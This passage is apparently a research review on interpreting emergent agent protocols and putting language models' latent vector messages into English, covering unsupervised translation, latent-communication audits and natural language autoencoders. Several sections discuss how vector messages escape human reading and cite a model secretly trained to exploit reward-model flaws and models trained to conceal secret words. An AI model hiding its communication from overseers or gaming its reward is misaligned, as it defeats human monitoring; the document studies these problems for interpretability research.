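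Carmeli and colleagues tested this on sets of objects that shared one or four concepts. Scores in their main experiments ranged from 0.23 to 0.73. The method also identifies symbols that cover several concepts, extra symbols for the same concept, and concepts with no symbol. In one run with an unusually wide channel, the agents classified 99.1 percent of objects correctly but used 3,899 different words for 17 concepts. The best assignment covered 46 of 4,000 word uses, because almost every word occurred only once. Small samples can inflate the score, since the algorithm chooses the assignment after seeing the counts, and Carmeli and colleagues found that the score stabilized only with more than about 500 messages.

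In a follow-up, *CtD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026), agents reached a perfect score of 1.00 on two datasets. They first practised on sets of objects that shared exactly one concept, with as many symbols available as there were concepts, and then described combinations. Without the first stage, they scored 0.25 and 0.47. This shows that agents can adopt human categories when researchers build the training sets around them, but not that they would find those categories on their own. When the team encoded the objects as QR codes, which have no visible part for each concept, the score was 0.17 even though the agents were right 95 percent of the time.

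One-to-one matching also assumes that single symbols carry the meaning. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, drop that assumption. Their program finds the string of symbols and the set of concepts that best predict each other, removes that pair from the data and repeats. In one protocol it matched "7, 7" to "not blue" and "3, 6" to "not gray", which a dictionary of single symbols would have missed. Their method also allows synonyms, but like Carmeli's it can only find meanings on a list of concepts that people supply.

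### Rules from positions that never change

The ASRD program of Vanderplaetse and colleagues looks for message positions that stay constant across all images with a given attribute. It can also find rules that involve several symbols. When positions vary together, it records them as a combination, and it discards positions that are the same whatever the attribute's value. It tests basic attributes such as shape, and also attributes derived from them, such as whether both shapes are filled in.

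For the drawings of two shapes, one sender's messages had ten positions, seven of which never changed. The third position always held 12 when both shapes were empty circles. It also held 12 when the shapes were empty squares or crosses, and then the ninth position always held 10. If both shapes were filled but different, all three variable positions held 10. ASRD's rules therefore give the symbol for a known attribute, but inferring the attribute from the symbol can produce errors, because a 12 in the third position can appear with circles, squares or crosses.

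The rules are also all-or-nothing, so a single exception in a group is enough to hide a pattern. To reduce this problem on the drawings, Vanderplaetse and colleagues dropped any message that made up less than 15 percent of a sender's messages for a given combination of shapes and position. This makes the rules cleaner than the protocol the listeners dealt with. The listeners found the target only 24 percent of the time with this type of sender.

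ASRD does not examine what the listener does, so it may find patterns that the listener ignores. Editing a message could test whether the listener uses a pattern. If the third position marks empty shapes, changing it from 12 to 10 should make the listener more likely to choose a drawing with filled shapes.

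## Translating whole messages into sentences

Dictionaries and rules give meanings to single symbols or positions, so a reader still has to combine those meanings. A neural translator turns the whole message into an English sentence. It usually learns from pairs of messages and sentences, which researchers can make by running the sender on captioned photographs.

### Training on messages and captions

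Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, trained translators on pairs of messages and captions. Their agents learned a protocol from 50,000 photographs in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with five human captions each. The sender then described another 50,000 COCO photographs, and the translator learned to predict each caption from the sender's message about that photograph.

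Yao and colleagues translated messages to measure how close a protocol is to human language, not to produce translations for people to read. They stopped training the translation model after two passes through the data, to favor protocols that already resembled English. They scored the translations with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. To check the measure, they took 200 snapshots of protocols from 20 training runs, trained a language model on each, and then trained it further on Romanian or Hebrew. The translation score correlated with the model's success at 0.76 for Romanian and 0.83 for Hebrew. The agents' accuracy in the game had slightly weaker correlations, at 0.67 and 0.74. Topographic similarity, a popular measure of whether similar pictures get similar messages, had almost no correlation with success.

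A protocol that is easy to translate therefore seems to share something with human languages, though not necessarily meaning. In the same study, training on meaningless strings of balanced brackets also helped language models learn human languages.

The pairs also bring back ordinary machine translation's bias towards what people usually say. Suppose a symbol marks pictures with a large pale area at the bottom, and most of those pictures show skiers on snow. The translator will write something like "a man skiing down a slope", since people write that about such pictures. The sentence will often describe the picture correctly, but the reader won't learn that the symbol marks the pale area.

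Reading the messages by eye has its own risks. Yao and colleagues remark that messages about transport might start with symbol 2340. Three of their twelve published examples do, two for pictures of aeroplanes and one for a picture of a man on a two-wheeled vehicle. But the message for a picture of an aeroplane and a truck starts with 1777.

### Training without pairs

Levy and colleagues trained their translator on agent messages and English captions without matching any message to a caption. They used a three-step method from *Reusing a Pretrained Language Model on Languages with Limited Corpora* (Chronopoulou, Stojanovski and Fraser, 2020), originally designed for human languages with less available text, such as Macedonian and Albanian.

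1. Train a language model on a large amount of English. The model sees sentences with some words hidden and learns to fill them in.
2. Add the symbols of the new language to the model's vocabulary and continue training on both languages. This gives words and symbols vectors in the same space.
3. Use the result as the starting point for a translator that works in both directions, and train it by denoising and back-translation.

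In denoising, the training program shuffles, deletes or blanks out some of the words in a caption or message, and the translator has to restore the original. This teaches the translator to write well-formed text in each language, but not how the two languages relate.

Back-translation makes that connection by having the translator turn a real message into English, however badly, and then training it to recover the message from that English. The translator also turns real captions into messages and trains to recover the captions. Its own translations serve only as input, so the target is always a real message or caption. The training pairs improve as the translations improve.

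The design of the second step strongly affects translation quality. Chronopoulou and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Their method scored 22.0 when translating from Macedonian into English. When they left English out of the second step, the model lost what it had learned and the score fell to 2.7.

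Back-translation needs a reasonable starting point, because a translator that starts by producing nonsense then trains on that nonsense. Kim, Graça and Ney (2020), in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, found that training without pairs scored 23.8 from German into English, compared with 39.5 for training on pairs. From Chinese, the scores were 1.5 and 26.2. In all their experiments, systems with 50,000 sentence pairs beat the best results without pairs. Yao and colleagues used the same number of pairs, so leaving them out would probably reduce accuracy. The advantage of leaving them out is that the translator never learns to attach a particular caption to a particular message. The method could also work where no pairs exist, such as for whale calls.

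### How statistics can align two languages

A translator may be able to learn that a symbol means "zebra" without ever being shown a zebra, because words differ in how they relate to other words, and those relations may carry over into another language. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (Marchisio, Duh and Koehn, 2020) describes one way to exploit this. A program represents each word by a vector based on the words around it, then lists the word's similarities to all other words in the same language, from highest to lowest. A word with two near-synonyms and few other relatives has a different list from a word with dozens of moderately similar neighbours. These lists don't depend on what the words are called, so the program can pair words from the two languages whose lists are similar. It then finds the linear map that best fits these pairs, uses the map to find better pairs,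 and repeats.

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) gives a translation example that can be solved by hand. The Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". The English ones are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small crustaceans). "Bwytaodd" occurs in every Welsh sentence, so it should mean "eat". Only "siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so it should mean "shark". "Eog", which occurs with "siarc", is then "salmon", and "bennog" must be "herring".

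Their theory assumes a correct translator, such as a mermaid fluent in both English and whale, and asks when a program could find it without examples. The program has a "prior", which gives the plausibility of any English text, and it chooses the translator whose output is most plausible overall. In one model, every sentence states a relation between two things, as in the Welsh example. With at least 99 percent probability, the share of sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most of the order of

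log n / (α² d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

Here r is the number of words in the unknown language, n is the number of words in English, and m is the number of sentences available. The average number of relations per word is d, and α measures how far the two languages agree about which relations hold, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). More text shrinks the second term but not the first. If two words have matching sets of relations, they can't be told apart, however much text is available. A richer language has fewer such ambiguities, so it can be translated with less agreement between the two languages.

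The other model assumes nothing about sentence structure, only that some sentences, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense in any language. A wrong translator will eventually turn a sensible message into nonsense, and the program can then reject that translator. Suppose there are 100,000 candidate translators and half of all possible sentences are nonsense. Each new message eliminates about half of the wrong candidates, so after 17 messages about one is left. In general, the error is at most of the order of log |Θ| / (α min(m, |T|)), where |Θ| is the number of candidate translators, |T| is the number of texts in the unknown language, and α is now the share of sentences that are nonsense.

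Both results concern what the data could reveal in principle, not whether a computer can find the best translator in a reasonable time. They also provide little assurance that small protocols can be translated accurately. If the two languages have equally many words and agree completely, half of all possible relations hold, and text is unlimited, the full version of the first bound falls below 100 percent error only for languages of more than 4,000 words. The agents in Levy and colleagues' study had 64 symbols. The bound is loose, and Goldwasser and colleagues found in simulations with ten words that more agreement reduced errors, but the theorem guarantees nothing for a protocol with 64 symbols.

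The theory also requires the correct translation to have some probability under the prior. For agents that compare the brightness of two patches, the correct translation would be something like "brighter at the top left", which hardly anyone writes in a caption. A translator that has learned to write captions will instead produce an ordinary one about people or animals. The method therefore assumes that the agents' messages are about the kinds of things people mention in captions, so fluent captions are not evidence for that assumption.

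### Four games with the same photographs

Levy and colleagues trained agents on COCO photographs. The sender saw the target and sent six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and the receiver chose among ten photographs. Both agents used the same vision network, which had already learned to classify labelled images. The nine distractors came from one of four sources. For a picture of a giraffe, they could be

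- random photographs;
- other photographs of giraffes (the "category" game);
- photographs from the same broad class, such as cows (the "supercategory" game);
- photographs from nine different categories other than giraffes (the "inter-category" game).

The English text consisted of captions for the same collection of images. This helps because the messages and the captions then cover the same subjects in the same proportions. Marchisio and colleagues found that translation without paired examples deteriorates rapidly when the two bodies of text come from different domains.

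BLEU compares a translation with a reference, in this case a human caption of the sender's photograph. For n from 1 to 4, let p_n be the share of the translation's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. If the translation has c words and the reference has r, then

BLEU = 100 × exp(min(1 − r/c, 0) + ¼ (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄)).

The first term penalises translations shorter than the reference. Each photograph has five captions, and Levy and colleagues used the one that gave the highest score.

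The CLIP score compares the translation with the photograph rather than with the captions. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give similar vectors to pictures and captions that belong together. The score is the cosine similarity between the photograph's vector and the translation's vector.

| Messages from | Target found among ten | Message entropy | BLEU | CLIP score |
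|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random game | 80.2% | 7.8 | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Category game | 70.5% | 6.8 | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Supercategory game | 77.4% | 9.3 | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Inter-category game | 78.4% | 7.7 | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 14.3 | 0.07 | 0.151 |
| Chinese captions | – | – | 5.65 | – |

Real captions have a CLIP score of 0.29, so the best translations close a little under a third of the gap between the untrained agents and human captions. The reported standard errors are about 0.02, which is too large to tell from the CLIP scores which game gives the best translations. BLEU scores differ more clearly between games, and the inter-category game has the highest. Levy and colleagues suspect that its distractors encourage the sender to name the target's category. BLEU did not rise with difficulty, although they had expected harder games to produce more translatable messages.

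All these BLEU scores are low. An ordinary captioning network, which takes the photograph itself as input, scored 26.3 when Yao and colleagues trained it on 50,000 captions and 35.8 when they trained it on the full collection. The comparison is only rough because the scoring differs in detail.

Untrained agents are also a weak baseline. Many COCO captions contain phrases such as "a man standing on a", so even a fluent caption of the wrong photograph would probably score more than 0.07. Some of the gap between 0.07 and 9.21 may therefore come from the translator learning to write fluent captions. Shuffling the finished translations among the photographs and rescoring them would show how much of the score depends on the right message.

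The comparison with Chinese shows roughly what the method can do with a real language. It doesn't show that agents' messages are closer to English than Chinese is, because only about 30,000 images had Chinese captions, far fewer than had agent messages. In one published example, the method translated a Chinese caption about two zebras strolling on grassland fluently but wrongly as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." The theory predicts this kind of ambiguity, since captions say much the same things about zebras and elephants. Anyone who reads Chinese can spot the error, but nobody can read an emergent protocol to check its translations.

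### Details that the message did not carry

For one photograph of a laptop and a monitor, the translation was "A table with a laptop and a mouse," although there was no mouse in the picture. Levy and colleagues attribute the error to the captions, which are nearly all about the same length, so the translator adds words until its sentence is long enough.

BLEU rewards this habit. The human caption was "A white table with a laptop and another monitor." Ignoring capitals and full stops, the translation with the mouse scores 48 against it. The shorter translation "a table with a laptop" is entirely correct but would score only 32, because the penalty for short translations outweighs the gain in accuracy.

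The entropy column indicates how much detail the messages could have carried. Levy and colleagues don't state the unit, but bits are the only one consistent with the size of their dataset. A sender that used about 110 messages equally often would have an entropy of 6.8 bits. COCO captions average ten and a half words and describe far more than 110 kinds of scene, so much of the detail in the translations must come from the translator's knowledge of captions.

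In the category game, a message that only repeats symbol 53 was translated as "A man riding a skateboard down a street." With symbol 55 in front of the repeats, the translation was "A herd of sheep grazing on a lush green field." With symbol 44 in front, it was "Two men are playing a video game together", which matches the human caption word for word. These examples come from the thousand translations with the highest BLEU scores. The messages may well distinguish people from sheep, but they can hardly have a separate part for the street, the lushness of the field or the video game. The translator can still get such details right because it has learned what usually appears together in photographs. Systems that put a language model's activations into words can also add details that the activations don't encode.

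A caption also conveys the meaning of a message poorly, because one message covers many photographs. In a separate test, Levy and colleagues used only images with a single labelled object and sorted them by message. For 45 percent of messages, more than 70 percent of the images came from one broad class, such as animals. For the other 55 percent, a translation that names an animal will be wrong for at least three images in ten, even if it describes most of the others well. The fault may lie in the translation, since the message could stand for something that the animals and the other objects have in common.

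Nearly all the test messages had also appeared in training. Only 0.8 percent were new in the category game, and 6.9 percent in the supercategory game. This is not leakage in the usual sense, because the translator was never given the correct caption for any of these messages. But it could have succeeded by matching each common message to one stock sentence, without learning what any symbol contributes. A separate score for the new messages would help show whether it can translate unfamiliar combinations of symbols.

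### Testing a translator on its own protocol

Levy and colleagues also trained several pairs of agents on the same game from different random starting points, and translated each protocol separately. A photograph's translation score in one protocol had almost no correlation with its score in another. Even if one pair's messages about tennis translate well, another pair's may not, so each protocol needs its own test. Some of the variation may come from the translators, since Marchisio and colleagues found that random differences in training can change the results dramatically. Training several translators on the same protocol would show how much of the variation comes from them.

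One possible test uses only the English output. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes translating a conversation turn by turn and checking how often the translated turns make more sense in their original order than when shuffled. In the paper's experiments with human languages, the results agreed closely with scores based on reference translations. The test could work for agents that hold long exchanges, but not for the games described here, because each message belongs to a separate round and the order means nothing.

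Levy and colleagues suggest a test for these games but did not run it. The translator turns a message into English and then back into a message, and the receiver tries to find the target from the result. If the receiver does nearly as well as it does with the original message, the English has kept the information the receiver needs. The translator already works in both directions, so the test would require little new training. The team did compare messages translated from English with the agents' own messages, and BLEU ranged from 14.6 in the supercategory game to 39.3 in the category game. But a translator can score well on the category game's messages by repeating symbol 53, and only the receiver's choices would show whether it got the symbols needed to find the target right.

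A translator could still pass this test with false translations. If it always writes "elephant" for the zebra message and turns "elephant" back into the zebra message, the receiver will find the zebra every time. Back-translation even trains the translator to be consistent in this way. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar puzzle, in which two beings talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

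Starting from a human caption would close this gap. A person describes the target, the translator turns the description into a message, and the receiver chooses. If the translator has swapped zebras and elephants, the receiver will now look for the wrong animal. Like the replayed driving games of Andreas and colleagues, this test checks only the translation from English into the protocol. The sentences the translator writes for human readers would still need a separate test.

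## Putting the hidden-state messages of language models into words

The agents in the earlier sections had to develop their own messages, but language models can already produce English and usually use it to communicate when several work together as agents. Some developers now let them exchange the vectors they compute internally instead, so neuralese reappears in much larger systems. This is called latent communication, and *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 methods for it.

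### Vectors in place of sentences

One reason to avoid text is the extra computation, since the sender has to generate a message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the receiver then has to process every token again. Text also loses information. Liu estimates that a single token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while the vector from which the model chose it takes up more than 40,000 bits and also reflects which other tokens were likely. However, 40,000 bits is the vector's storage size, and another model may be able to use only a small part of it. If models send vectors instead of text, developers can't read the messages, so Liu favours text wherever people need to check the work.

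The simplest methods send embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input. One of them, CIPHER, averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by the probability the sender assigns to each. Other methods send hidden states, the vectors that one layer of the network passes to the next. The largest group sends key-value caches, which store the results that every layer computed for earlier tokens and uses to generate the next one. A receiver with the sender's cache can continue as if it had read the sender's text.

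In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) built Interlat, a system that sends hidden states from one agent to another. The sender writes a plan for a task, and Interlat saves the last layer's vector just before each token of the plan. A small adapter network rescales these vectors. The receiver gets the task in words, followed by the rescaled vectors, which take the place of word embeddings.

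The receiver has to learn to read this input. It is trained to act correctly and to give different outputs for messages from different tasks. A third term in the training objective keeps its outputs close to those the English plan would produce. Training on vectors alone was unstable, so Du and colleagues replaced a varying share of them with the plan's ordinary word embeddings.

The plan that the sender wrote serves as a rough translation of a full-length Interlat message. Du and colleagues then trained another model to produce messages of as few as eight vectors without writing any text. These shorter messages have no such translation, but they cut communication time by a factor of up to 24.

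### Whether the receiver uses the message

Translating a message is of little use unless its content affects the receiver. Du and colleagues tested for this effect by changing the receiver's input on Alfworld, a set of simulated household tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Receiver's input | Qwen 7B, seen tasks | Qwen 7B, unseen tasks | Llama 8B, seen tasks | Llama 8B, unseen tasks |
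|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message for this task | 70.5 | 65.4 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| No message | 62.1 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 58.4 |
| Message for another task | 61.4 | 61.9 | 65.0 | 63.4 |
| Random vectors with similar statistics | 65.7 | 64.9 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| English plan, with a receiver trained on such plans | 67.1 | 64.9 | 69.4 | 70.8 |

Messages for another task helped much less than the right ones, or not at all. Some of that difference comes from training, which rewarded the receiver for reacting differently to right and wrong messages. The control with random vectors is more worrying, because on unseen tasks they brought the Qwen receiver within half a point of its score with real messages, although the Llama receiver lost six points. The advantage over English is also small, and English plans did slightly better overall on a set of mathematics problems.

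*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (July 2026) examines a different system, LatentMAS, more systematically. In LatentMAS, the sender takes 40 reasoning steps without writing any words, then passes its key-value cache to the receiver. The audit intercepts the cache and gives the receiver one of four things: the original message, no message, the sender's message about another problem from the same test, or a message the receiver produced itself with the same amount of computation. The rest of the receiver's input stays the same.

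The audit defines five measures. One tests whether the message encodes the correctness of the sender's own answer, but the audit reports no result for it. Two measure how far the receiver's predictions shift when a message is present and when its subject changes. The last two measure how much more accurate the receiver is with a message about the right problem than with one about a different problem, and with the sender's message than with the receiver's own.

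A message's total effect on accuracy is the effect of a message about another problem plus what the right content adds. The table gives these in percentage points for two sizes of the Qwen3 model.

| Test and model | Total effect | Effect of a message about another problem | Added by the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| School mathematics, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
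| Competition mathematics, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Competition mathematics, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| Science questions, 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Science questions, 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

The smaller model clearly used the content of messages in both kinds of mathematics. In school mathematics, the total effect doesn't show this, because receiving any message did about as much harm as the content did good. For the larger model in competition mathematics, four-fifths of the gain remained when the message was about a different problem, so even a perfect translation of the message's content would not explain most of the gain.

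In the same test, the larger model's own messages about the right problem were no better than no message, so the sender's messages about the wrong problem did about eight points better than they did. The audit doesn't explain why. These figures come from one run on 40 problems, so a difference of ten points is only four problems. The audit gives no pass or fail verdict, and it doesn't cover Interlat or any other system in Liu's survey.

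### Describing a vector and rebuilding it

If a receiver does use the content, a translator still has to put it into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the most developed technique for doing this with a language model's vectors, the natural language autoencoder. The technique needs no examples of vectors with known meanings. Training uses two copies of the model under study, a describer and a rebuilder, and repeats four steps.

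1. Run the original model on a text and save its vector h at one layer and one token.
2. Insert h into the describer's prompt, where a word's embedding would go, and ask for a description of its content.
3. Give the rebuilder only the description, and have it produce a vector ĥ.
4. Adjust the rebuilder to bring ĥ closer to h, and adjust the describer to make descriptions that lead to close matches more likely.

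The score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average vector. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three of Anthropic's Claude models.

The score does not measure whether the descriptions are in readable English, and in early experiments some describers began writing garbled text while their scores rose. The team therefore begins by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the text and listed what a language model would need to keep track of at that point. This training alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty then keeps the describer's style close to that of the summaries.

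### A rebuilt vector and a listener's belief

Belief matching compares listeners' beliefs, whereas reconstruction compares vectors, so the two criteria can rank descriptions in opposite orders. Suppose a receiver acts on only one component of the message, which accounts for 1 percent of the variance. A description of that component would let people predict the receiver's actions perfectly but score only 0.01 on reconstruction, while a description of everything else would score 0.99 without including anything the receiver acts on.

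The studies in this section use natural language autoencoders to describe vectors inside a single model, and none applies them to messages between agents. The method would have to be adapted for that. An autoencoder typically reads one vector from one layer, whereas Interlat sends a vector for every token and LatentMAS sends results from all layers. Describing one vector takes about 500 tokens, so describing a message of 100 vectors would take 50,000. Claude also writes the initial summaries from a text, and Interlat's compressed messages have no text of their own.

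Researchers could at least test a translator for such messages by sending the receiver the rebuilt message and checking whether it acts as it did on the original. The comparison should include a message about another problem, since the audit found that such messages can provide most of the benefit.

### Editing a description to change what the model does

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a related test within a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which it usually completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its vector at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt vectors from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's vector. With a large enough change, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse"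 and "house" became the most common endings, though the method worked only about half the time.

Entirely replacing the model's vector with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning. Whether full replacement works matters for messages because a receiver would get the whole rebuilt vector, not a small correction to the original.

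In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, and applying the difference in the same way, produced more odd answers than a random change did. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edited word was not the answer. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

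The describer and rebuilder don't seem to have developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly. However, the descriptions contain many false statements, and further training did not make these less common. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their general themes, and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens.

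### Identifying a vector without explaining it

Critics argue that the false statements follow from the training criterion. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives the example of a description with two claims, that a vector responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the vector. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt vector.

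Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which is some evidence that truth matters to the score. However, deleting false claims on a related topic also did more harm than deleting unrelated false claims. The critics take this as a sign that the rebuilder responds to how close a claim is to the topic, and that true claims help because they are usually the closest. They add that every deleted claim was about the text, not the model's reasoning.

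*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the objection with a referential game. The target was a vector from a conversation with the model Qwen2.5-7B, and the candidates were descriptions. The rebuilder acted as the listener, turning each candidate into a vector and choosing the one closest to the target. It chose the right description in all 320 comparisons when the distractors described other conversations. When the distractors were near copies of the right description with one claim changed, such as "copyright" for "trademark", it chose correctly only 60.2 percent of the time. The margin of error for that result includes 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

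The angles between the vectors show why. Making one claim false increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and a description of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. The rebuilder therefore penalised a light rewording about thirty times as heavily as a false claim. Like agents that only have to tell a dog from a car, the describer never had to rule out a close alternative during training.

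The result is probably somewhat too negative, because the test assumes that the original descriptions were true. Such descriptions contain many false claims, so some of the edits must have replaced one false claim with another, and in those cases the rebuilder would not be expected to do better with the original. The test also used only 35 conversations and covered only claims that a reader could check against them. Nobody knows whether claims about a model's plans would do better or worse.

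An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï summarises, supports the critics more directly. They started one autoencoder on implausible summaries instead of plausible ones. Its reconstruction score was almost the same as the ordinary version's (0.68 against 0.70), but a language model judged only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the ordinary version. Training for reconstruction did very little to correct the describer's implausible claims.

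### Knowledge that the describer adds

Because a describer is a language model with its own knowledge, its description may include information that the vector doesn't contain. Denamganaï reports that Li and colleagues found this often happens with methods of this kind, and that existing benchmarks could not reveal it because the conversation alone was enough to answer their questions. Denamganaï also cites Anurin, who found that released autoencoders mostly summarise the preceding text.

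The problem affects one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' most impressive results. They studied a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers. The training included invented documents about an Oxford study of those flaws. An auditing program with a natural language autoencoder could discover the hidden motive without access to this training data, and some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the Oxford study. But the describer began as a copy of the same model, so it had learned about the study too.

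A describer copied from the sender could add something that the sender knew but never put in the message. This may not matter to an auditor, who wants to find out what the model knows, but it would be a serious fault in translation, because the reader would think that the receiver knew it too.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found evidence that the descriptions do more than repeat what a model would report about a text. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the native language of an essay's writer, the age of a blogger and the period of a book, phrasing each question in 32 ways. For almost every phrasing, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own vectors than when it read the text. The result doesn't show how much of this information was in the vectors and how much the describer inferred. The larger Claude Opus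 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a capable reader could use.

### From one model to its fine-tuned versions

Agents often get extra training for their roles, as Interlat's receiver did, and training a new autoencoder for each agent would take a lot of compute. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether an existing autoencoder still works after a model gets extra training. They used four models and 20 lightly retrained versions of each, with every version trained to conceal a different secret word.

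The reconstruction score rose by 0.08 to 0.12 on the retrained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, and changed little for two Gemma models. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral prompts and by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret. Light retraining is therefore often harmless, but it can lower the score a lot on the subject of the retraining. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B was useless on a version trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

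These scores have the weakness that Denamganaï identified, so the team's tests of the words themselves are more informative. One test combined vectors, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions named the expected word ("queen" in this example) 80 to 87 percent of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Similar arithmetic failed on the protocol that Lan and colleagues studied, but the team's vectors came from models trained on human text.

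In another test, Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's vector from the retrained model's and generated a description of the difference. For most of the retrained models, the descriptions revealed the secret word at some position in the prompt. They then trained two autoencoders further on such differences, with a bonus for naming the right word. On secret words left out of this training, the share of descriptions naming the word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent for the smaller Gemma model. The Qwen descriptions rarely named another model's secret word, so the describer had not just learned to list likely words.

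### Better inputs and the limits of longer training

Bazzani and Mossing also improved the autoencoder. Their describer receives vectors from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted summary of earlier positions. For the last 50 rounds of training, a language model also rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. The new version beat the standard one on most of their tests and made more accurate claims. The wider input would suit agents' messages better, since those can span many positions and layers.

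The reward for accuracy worked only when it was added late in training. When Bazzani and Mossing applied it throughout training, the describer learned to avoid errors by being vague. It described a notice about Korean courses and Cornell gift cards as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

Another variant, which received vectors from 12 consecutive tokens, learned a different shortcut, which was to quote the text. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. It scored about 0.8, but much of a high score can come from quotation, since a rebuilder given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, scored 0.64.

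Longer training did not solve these problems. Scores on all the tests improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 rounds. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the describer dropped this information to make room for details more useful for rebuilding the vector.

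## Testing whether people understand the messages

Most of the scores so far come from programs, including simulated listeners that stand in for people. These scores don't directly measure whether a person would understand a message. Researchers have tried to test that in several ways, which measure different things.

### Ways to involve people

The most direct test is to show participants the agent's raw message and the pictures the receiver saw, and ask which picture is the target. If the symbols are arbitrary, participants will do no better than chance, since nothing about symbol 7 suggests cars rather than dogs. This test is only useful if the form of the message could suggest its meaning, as a drawing can, or if participants also learn what some other messages mean.

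If participants read a translation instead, the study tests the protocol and the translator together. Participants may fail because of either one, or succeed because the translator added details that weren't in the message. Giving some participants translations from other rounds would show how often people find the target without the right message.

Participants can also learn the protocol by guessing, seeing the correct answer and trying again. In *Rat big, cat eaten! Ideas for a useful deep-agent protolanguage*, Baroni (2020) expects that people would make the effort once machines have a simple but sensible language, much as they do with children or in a foreign country. A protocol that mixes the letters of "red" and "car" into a single string would be harder to learn than some others. Galke and colleagues cite experiments in which adults learned made-up languages better and faster when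 the words had reusable parts. A feedback study should therefore compare the agents' protocol with made-up languages of the same size, with and without reusable parts. It should also end with new targets, because participants may have memorised the earlier ones.

Finally, a person can take the sender's place and send messages to the receiver in the agents' own protocol. This tests whether the person can predict how the receiver will react, which may differ from what the sender's messages reveal about the sender's situation. The receiver might have acted the same way without a message, so researchers need to measure how often that happens.

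### What to compare the scores with

The score expected from guessing is easy to calculate when one picture in ten is correct, but harder when a study also accepts near misses. Having people play the same game with each other shows how difficult the task is. Finding the target 60 percent of the time from an agent's messages is very good if people manage 65 percent from each other's descriptions, but poor if they manage 95 percent. The comparison is only fair if the human senders have the same limits as the agents, such as a maximum number of words or lines.

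Agent-to-agent play on the same rounds shows how well a trained receiver can use the messages. One can then express the human result as a share of the agents' gain over chance:

(people's score − chance) / (agents' score − chance).

With ten pictures to choose from, random guessing scores 10 percent on average. If agents score 90 percent and people score 30 percent, people achieve (30 − 10) / (90 − 10), or a quarter, of the agents' gain over guessing. The number of participants matters as well as the number of answers, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

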